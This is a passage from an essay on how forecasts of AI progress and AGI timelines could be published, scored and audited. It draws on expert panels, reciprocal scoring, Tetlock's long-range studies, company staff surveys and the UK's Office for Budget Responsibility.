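Kokotajlo's early dates also moved in one direction, but the record is less reliable. He and his colleagues inferred the first two medians from the 30% and 40% probabilities he had given for 2040. His next figure, 2030, was for a "point of no return", not AGI. He then kept his median at 2027 for about two years before moving it later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. Those four changes added more than three years in total. If he thought the chance was the same every year, the passage of time alone would have added only about one.

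Both men reversed direction in April 2026 and moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite faster progress in AI coding and a new version of METR's tests, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. The record therefore gives some sign that the two were slow to react before 2025, but their revisions since then have gone both ways.

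AI researchers' forecasts have moved in surveys too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The median for automating all human labor moved from 2164 to 2116. One revision can't establish a pattern, but the 69-year gap between the 2047 and 2116 medians is hard to explain by the time companies need to adopt a technology.

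A forecaster can also change her mind too much. If her probabilities are consistent, the squares of her changes should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), where p is her current probability. Suppose she goes from 50% to 70%, back to 40% and up to 70% again. Her squared changes are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to 0.22, but p(1 − p) has fallen by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. She might have received an unusual run of news, but if she kept doing this, she would almost certainly be overreacting. This test doesn't work on a list of medians, which is another reason to publish probabilities for fixed dates.

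### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues also changed what their dates mean. They had never made clear whether the dates accounted for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary notes implied that they did, but some of the group had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided that all their forecasts would now assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", because they consider this more informative than guessing how large any slowdown will be.

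A forecast that assumes no slowdown is useful to someone who wants to know how much extra time a slowdown would need to provide. But if governments do slow AI development, the forecast no longer applies, and nobody will learn whether its dates were accurate. The forecasters are also trying to bring about such a policy. Eleven days before the update, the AI Futures Project published proposals by Lifland, Halstead and others for pacing AI development in the United States.

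Even a small slowdown could cause a dispute. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, the forecasters could point to a licensing law, a shortage of permits for power stations or a company that delayed training for safety tests, and say that development had not gone as fast as it could. A critic could reply that something always slows development, so the condition would never hold. The new condition also complicates the revision test, because the dates given before and after August may not be forecasts of the same thing.

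A forecaster whose AGI forecast assumes no slowdown can turn it into an overall probability by adding two numbers, the chance of AGI with a slowdown and the chance that no slowdown happens. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks there is a 60% chance that no slowdown happens. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. Others can score the 34% whatever governments do, and can also score the 60% if she defines a slowdown by a particular law or limit.

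### Predicting the other panel

Another approach replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to look for the truth, the best way to predict its median is to look for the truth too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a natural one for people to converge on when they can't communicate. The organizer can pay out as soon as the forecasts are in.

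Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had its prizes drawn by lot. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so a more negative figure means a smaller error.

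| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central forecasts, predicting the panel's forecast worked as well as predicting the outcome. It worked slightly but significantly worse when people gave a range of probabilities. The experiment shows that people work harder and forecast better when they have to match a good panel. But its questions were resolved within four weeks and concerned quantities with plenty of recent data, so it can't show that the panel would forecast well on a question about the 2040s.

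Karger and colleagues describe several ways the method can fail. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They would win if they all worked hard and said 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero without doing any work. The researchers show that this shortcut stops being a good strategy if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work. Friends in different groups might also collude, and a forecaster with private information might ignore it because the others don't have it. Large teams reduce that last problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

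For AGI, the more serious danger is a bias that nearly everyone shares. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 but expects the other panel to say 20% will do best by saying 20%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. But the superforecasters of 2022 had strong records when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded people for agreeing with them and penalized anyone who said 50%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using reciprocal scores to supplement real outcomes, which is safer than relying on those scores alone.

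The method can also confuse the people who report the results. The average expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute first presented that figure as the probability of rapid progress. A footnote described a third quantity, the chance that "rapid" would be the panelists' most common choice. After readers pointed out the mismatch in November 2025, the institute changed its report to describe the 23% as a predicted share of panelists.

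The difference affects the numbers. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, and thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% will choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The best answer to the question as asked is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. Few people would do that sum in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question. The corrected report describes the question accurately, but nobody can tell how many panelists answered a different one. The institute chose the wording so that it could score the answers, and it could have kept that question while also asking for each expert's own probability.

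### What 25 years of waiting revealed

A few long-range forecasts have now reached their deadlines. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked a total of 47 forecasters which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked where borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 using average Brier scores, for which lower is better. The baseline gives every country a probability equal to how often the event actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand.

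| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Everyone's forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but even the 25-year forecasts beat the baseline. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders had no advantage over anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, while nobody has a comparable theory of secession.

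Skeptics can fairly point out that the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, that only 15 of the forecasters were specialists on nuclear weapons, and that the successes depend on India, Pakistan and North Korea. The results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they don't show that anyone can do it for AGI. AGI is a single event with no earlier cases, whereas Tetlock could ask about more than 20 possible nuclear powers at once.

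His question about nuclear war is a closer parallel. In 1997 the specialists on nuclear weapons gave a nuclear attack an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. No attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' forecasts for the next 100 years were almost the same, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had scored better didn't help with the longer forecast. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse score on that question, 0.85 against 0.73. Skeptics about AGI are in the same position, because they will keep their lead only until AGI arrives.

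Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's probabilities for different periods were consistent, which can be done without waiting for the outcome. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 10% chance within five years implies 19% within ten and 41% within 25. Most people raised their probabilities too little as the period grew. The specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to the constant-risk formula and were also the most accurate. An AGI forecaster may have good reason to think the yearly chance will change, but she should be able to say when and why.

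### Should forecasters publish dates that nobody can score yet?

Sarma and colleagues accept that the field has no settled AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration, but they still think timelines are useful. They argue that governments should use AGI dates to choose which futures to prepare for, instead of planning around the most likely year. Defense planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. On this view, a forecast of 2029 is useful if it leads an agency to consider what it would do in 2029, even if AGI comes in 2045. Some preparations, such as passing laws and training inspectors, take years, so officials have to guess about timing whether or not anybody publishes a forecast.

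The argument against publishing a date is that it gains an authority its author hasn't earned. Without a track record, readers can't tell whether to discount the forecast, and press coverage quickly loses the uncertainty, as when newspapers treated *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. Tetlock and colleagues describe skeptics who worry more about falsely assuring people that the unknowable is knowable than about missing chances to improve foresight. Governments can also do part of their planning without dates. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend acting on observable triggers, such as AI completing, on its own, software projects that take several weeks.

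Triggers reduce the need for dates but don't remove it, because a government that needs three years to prepare has to start before the trigger. Keeping timelines private wouldn't improve officials' guesses, and it would hide the reasoning from people who could find mistakes in it. So it is better to publish them, as long as nobody presents a date as the work of a proven AGI forecaster, since none exists yet. Forecasts can also be scored without being published. Tetlock promised his forecasters anonymity and could still grade them in 2022, because he had asked for probabilities at fixed dates and kept the answers for 25 years.

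## How should AI forecasts be published and scored?

Seasonal outlooks are relatively easy to score. Forecasters answer the same kind of question every season and measure the outcome in much the same way, and anyone can compare the result with climatology. NOAA has no stake in whether a winter is warm, and its outlook can't make one warmer. AI forecasting only partly meets these five conditions.

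| Condition | Seasonal outlooks | AI capability forecasts | AGI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | New outcomes every season | Dozens a year, but many share one cause | None so far |
| Stable instruments | Long records of temperature, rain and storms | Tests that wear out or change | No agreed test |
| Agreed baseline | Climatology | None, though a recent trend could serve | None |
| Forecaster with no stake | Public agencies | Outside panels, but not AI companies | Some outsiders, but not AI companies |
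| Outcome the forecast can't influence | Yes | Mostly, if the forecaster is an outsider | Doubtful |

The main weakness of capability forecasts is the benchmarks used to score them. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, so a benchmark will usually stop being useful before a five-year forecast of its score comes due. Companies also work directly on the scores, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise results on SWE-bench Verified. This work can raise a score without a matching gain in the capability it is meant to measure.

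Organizers can fix many of these problems for capability forecasts by naming the version of a test, choosing a baseline in advance and asking outsiders to forecast. For AGI, they could at least agree on a definition and a baseline. But AGI would arrive only once, so they can't score forecasts of its arrival over repeated cases. A widely believed date might also affect when AGI arrives, by attracting investment that brings it closer or prompting laws that delay it.

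### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to a weather service's routine. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes monthly surveys planned to run for three years. Each survey has five or six questions, and the questions' deadlines range from the end of 2025 to 2040. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

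The institute also offers prizes for accuracy. It uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. For quantities, it asks for three values, which the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the first value, each point of error adds three penalty units if the outcome is lower and one if it is higher. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by giving their honest estimate. Raising an honest first value by one point adds three units with a 25% chance and removes one unit with a 75% chance, so the expected penalty stays the same, and moving the value further increases it.

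Each question has a plan for missing data. If Epoch AI changed the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, for instance, the institute would pay for a test on the original ones. If no score were available, it would consult at least three specialists from outside the panel. Where no real data exist, panelists will estimate the current value on the day the answer is due. That is better than canceling the question, but panelists' estimates would then be used to score their own forecasts.

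About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part, and the rate was 3.5% among those from industry. People at leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, though no adjustment can recover what the missing people knew. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, which is proper but removes some of the best-informed forecasts.

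The institute began collecting forecasts before it had published its full method for awarding prizes, including how it would adjust scores for difficulty. It should have settled the method first, because the choice of score can change who wins. Its reports also give medians and ranges for whole groups, which show what experts expected as a group but not whether a particular expert deserves to be believed.

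The panel may help settle whether feedback improves forecasts, which the Good Judgment Project's experiments didn't test. The institute plans to show panelists how accurate their forecasts were and then see whether they improve. For a fair test, it would need to withhold the results from a randomly chosen group for a while.

Even a carefully worded question can exclude events that readers care about. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because the models had already been released. The ruling was correct, but anyone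 who hears in 2030 that no government had restricted an initial release will also need to know about the suspension.

In the same survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, and neither can if progress is moderate.

### Volunteers and company staff

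AI Digest's yearly survey has a public leaderboard and a deadline only a year away, so people learn quickly how they did, but respondents can skip questions. In the 2025 survey, the organizers updated some of the background figures several weeks after opening, so people answered the same question with different information. Eli Lifland decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method but also entered forecasts. The AI Futures Project disclosed that he kept his name off the leaderboard for that reason. Nothing suggests that he favored himself, but the judge should be someone who did not enter forecasts.

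Metaculus covers far more subjects and lets people revise their forecasts as news arrives. But its crowd forecast can also move because different people are answering. It also depends on volunteers, so an executive who predicts AGI on a podcast doesn't have to enter a probability there.

Companies mostly make their predictions outside any of these arrangements. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult put similar questions to 10,980 US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. These percentages are shares of people, so they don't show how likely each person thought the discovery was. If every employee gave it a 60% chance, the survey could report that 100% expected it, and it would be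 unfair to mark the company down for overconfidence if the discovery didn't come.

Some of the other answers would be easier to check. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey, says that most staff expected US unemployment, then 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030. Their answers also implied economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 2.2% in the year before the survey. Both forecasts can be checked against official statistics. The median employee also expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of building a new AI model by the end of 2030, but only AI companies could measure that.

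A few of the forecasts can be scored sooner. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that nine in ten employees thought AI would carry out a research study on its own by 2027, and that 95% expected Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year. Someone would have to judge whether a study met the first description, while the headcount forecast can be checked against a figure from the company.

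Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said the company published the survey because it is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may show what is coming. TecnoAndroid points to a conflict of interest, since Anthropic sells AI and the value of AI companies depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. NDTV adds that the survey reports employees' personal views, not company plans. Anthropic can therefore benefit from the headline without having made a forecast itself.

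Anthropic could easily score the predictions in another of its surveys. It asked about 9,700 users how much of their work AI could do now and how much it would be able to do in 12 months. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year (The New Indian Express, *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*). Anthropic could ask the same people the first question a year later and compare their answers with their predictions.

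Anthropic has also published three scenarios for the AI economy. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that some economists doubt growth will reach the levels in the more dramatic scenarios. Judging later who forecast better will require both sides' probabilities for particular growth rates.

### A legal duty to look back

Economic forecasting in the United Kingdom offers a model for AI forecasts. Until 2010 the Treasury produced the official forecasts, and the government had a reason to prefer optimistic ones. The independent Office for Budget Responsibility has produced them since. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the office to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once every financial year. The office publishes the results in a forecast evaluation report. It does these assessments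 itself, but the Act also provides for an outside review of its work at least every five years.

The office must base its forecasts on the government's current policies, which creates much the same difficulty as a forecast of AGI "without a slowdown". Suppose it forecasts borrowing of £90 billion, a new government adds £30 billion of spending, and borrowing comes to £130 billion. The forecast is off by £40 billion, but only £10 billion of that is due to the office's judgment. Someone has to estimate the effect of the new policy, and critics can dispute the estimate, but the whole calculation is public. AI forecasters who assume no slowdown could publish the same kind of breakdown.

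The comparison has limits, because an AI company that forecasts its own products partly controls both the outcome and the information about it. The office doesn't run the economy, and statisticians would measure growth and borrowing even if nobody forecast them.

### What a published forecast should contain

A workable record needs little more than a paragraph for each question. The Anthropic employees' expectation about unemployment could become a forecast like this one, with invented probabilities:

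> This is version 1 of forecast 12, dated January 15, 2027. The chance that the US unemployment rate will exceed 12% in at least one month after today is 3% by the end of 2028, 12% by the end of 2030 and 25% by the end of 2035. The source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted rate, as first published. If the bureau stops publishing it, three named economists with no forecast on this question will estimate it. The baseline chances for the same dates are 3%, 5% and 11%.

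The baseline comes from history. Unemployment exceeded 12% in only one of the 79 years from 1948 to 2026, during the pandemic. If the yearly chance is always 1 in 79, the chance of at least one such year in the next four is

> 1 − (78/79)⁴ ≈ 5%

An employee who said 60% for 2030 would have a Brier penalty of 0.36 if unemployment didn't rise above 12%, compared with 0.0025 for the baseline. If unemployment did rise above 12%, the employee's penalty would be 0.16 and the baseline's 0.90. Giving three dates lets readers see a first result after two years.

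For a benchmark, the baseline could assume that the score will rise by as much next year as it did last year. The best FrontierMath score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025, so this baseline would have predicted about 57% for the end of 2026. The actual score had reached 94% by September. A forecast of 75% would have been far too low but would still have shown skill by beating the baseline, while a forecast of 45% would have done worse than the baseline. Publishing a no-change baseline as well would help, because it is hard to beat when progress stalls.

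Once the forecast is out, its wording should stay fixed. If the forecaster finds a flaw, she should open a new question and leave the old one on the record. She can change her probabilities whenever she likes, as long as an outside archive keeps a dated copy of every version. The reviewers could then score the version that was current on January 1 each year, so that she gains nothing by waiting.

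The person who decides the outcome should not have made a forecast on the question or work for a company it concerns. The organizer also has to set the rule for missing measures at the start. If there is no good substitute for a measure, the organizer may declare in advance that the question will lapse if that measure is missing, but should publish the number of lapsed questions beside the scores. A forecaster with 20 good results has shown less if 30 other questions lapsed than if only two did.

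The review should also follow a fixed schedule, perhaps every March. It should list every question that came due, compare the forecasts with the baseline and explain the largest errors. It should also group questions that depend on the same thing, such as the general pace of AI progress, so that readers don't mistake one surprise for many separate misses.

### How much would it cost?

Writing and settling forecasting questions used to require a lot of skilled labor, but AI can now do much of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that began with 2,500 news articles and notes on company revenues. AI agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents removed duplicates and questions that were ambiguous, poor or hard to settle, leaving 1,499 with deadlines no later than the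 end of December 2025.

In January, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth settled the 131 cases where they disagreed. An expert checked 100 questions chosen at random and found four errors. Two answers were reversed, and two questions should have had no answer because the named source hadn't published the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, though the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. They also estimate that about 4% of the questions should have been canceled, which compares well with about 8% on Metaculus.

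The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, or eight working weeks. Checking only the 131 disputed ones would take about 28 hours, but would miss any error on which the first three agents agreed. Those agents accepted search results too readily and, on their own, would not have canceled any questions.

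A few incorrectly recorded outcomes can matter when forecasters' scores are close. If 2% of outcomes are reversed, a perfect forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.02 instead of 0. The scores of the best two AI models that Bosse and colleagues tested differed by only 0.015. The errors would affect both models, so the comparison still has some value, but a public scoreboard should let forecasters appeal and have a person check the disputed outcomes.

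This evidence comes from news questions on 12 topics, such as regulation, markets, courts and hurricanes. None of the topics was AI, and no question ran for more than about three months. The savings will probably be large for questions about benchmark scores and company revenues, but small for a question such as whether AI "substantially assisted" in a proof, because the answer is hard to judge. ForecastBench already collects new questions and answers every night, as Epoch AI explains, so the routine part of scoring now takes little work.

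### Should AI companies have to publish forecasts?

Companies have information that outside panels lack, including how their unreleased models perform. They also use forecasts in decisions about safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The survey was about what the model might do within three months if its tools improved modestly, so it was a forecast with a deadline. A poor forecast of this kind could lead a company to underestimate a danger.

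A forecast can be scored without being published immediately. A company could reasonably worry that publishing its forecasts early would reveal trade secrets. If it gave a high probability to a jump in coding ability next spring, for example, rivals would know when to expect a new model. The company could instead file its forecasts with an outside auditor and publish them after the deadline. The auditor would have to count every forecast filed, or the company could file ten and publish only the best. Delay also takes away the public's advance warning, so forecasts about serious dangers should go to a regulator at once.

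Investors are a harder problem, because a prediction of rapid progress can raise a company's value today, while a bad score might not arrive until 2030, after the executives have sold their shares. A cautious prediction might frighten investors or bring a lawsuit. But companies already publish revenue forecasts, and a 1995 US law gives listed companies some protection for forward-looking statements with adequate warnings, though not in an initial public offering. Scoring would make exaggeration visible over time, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to exaggerate. In the meantime, readers should treat a company's forecast as a statement from an interested party.

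Rivals could also respond to a forecast of fast progress by speeding up. Sarma and colleagues describe a related problem with measurements of how far AI has automated AI research. A company may hesitate to be the only one sharing its figures because of competition and fear of regulation or bad publicity. If all the companies submitted forecasts on the same day, and an independent body published only the range and the median, no company would have to go first. This would also hide which company was accurate, so the body should still score each company privately and could release the individual results later.

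The last objection is that a company's dates are often goals rather than forecasts, like OpenAI's date for an AI research intern. A company can address this by publishing its probability of meeting each goal, though it might still protect its score by delaying a release or training a model for a particular test. Companies would have less room to influence their scores if the questions covered results across all companies, as measured by outsiders.

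Sarma and colleagues come closest to proposing that AI companies be required to publish probabilities and have them scored, though they do not go that far. They want companies to track the automation of their own research in a standard format, possibly under voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by government. They also want independent institutions to compare influential models of AI progress with what happens.

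A full duty modeled on the British one seems premature while the tests are so unstable and nobody has tried the procedure. It would be better to start with short-term forecasts that companies already rely on, such as the one about Claude Opus 4.6. Each employee would give a probability to an outside evaluator, who would test the model three months later and score the answers. Sixteen answers to one question are still only one case, so the company would need to repeat this with each new model before anyone could say how good its judgment was.
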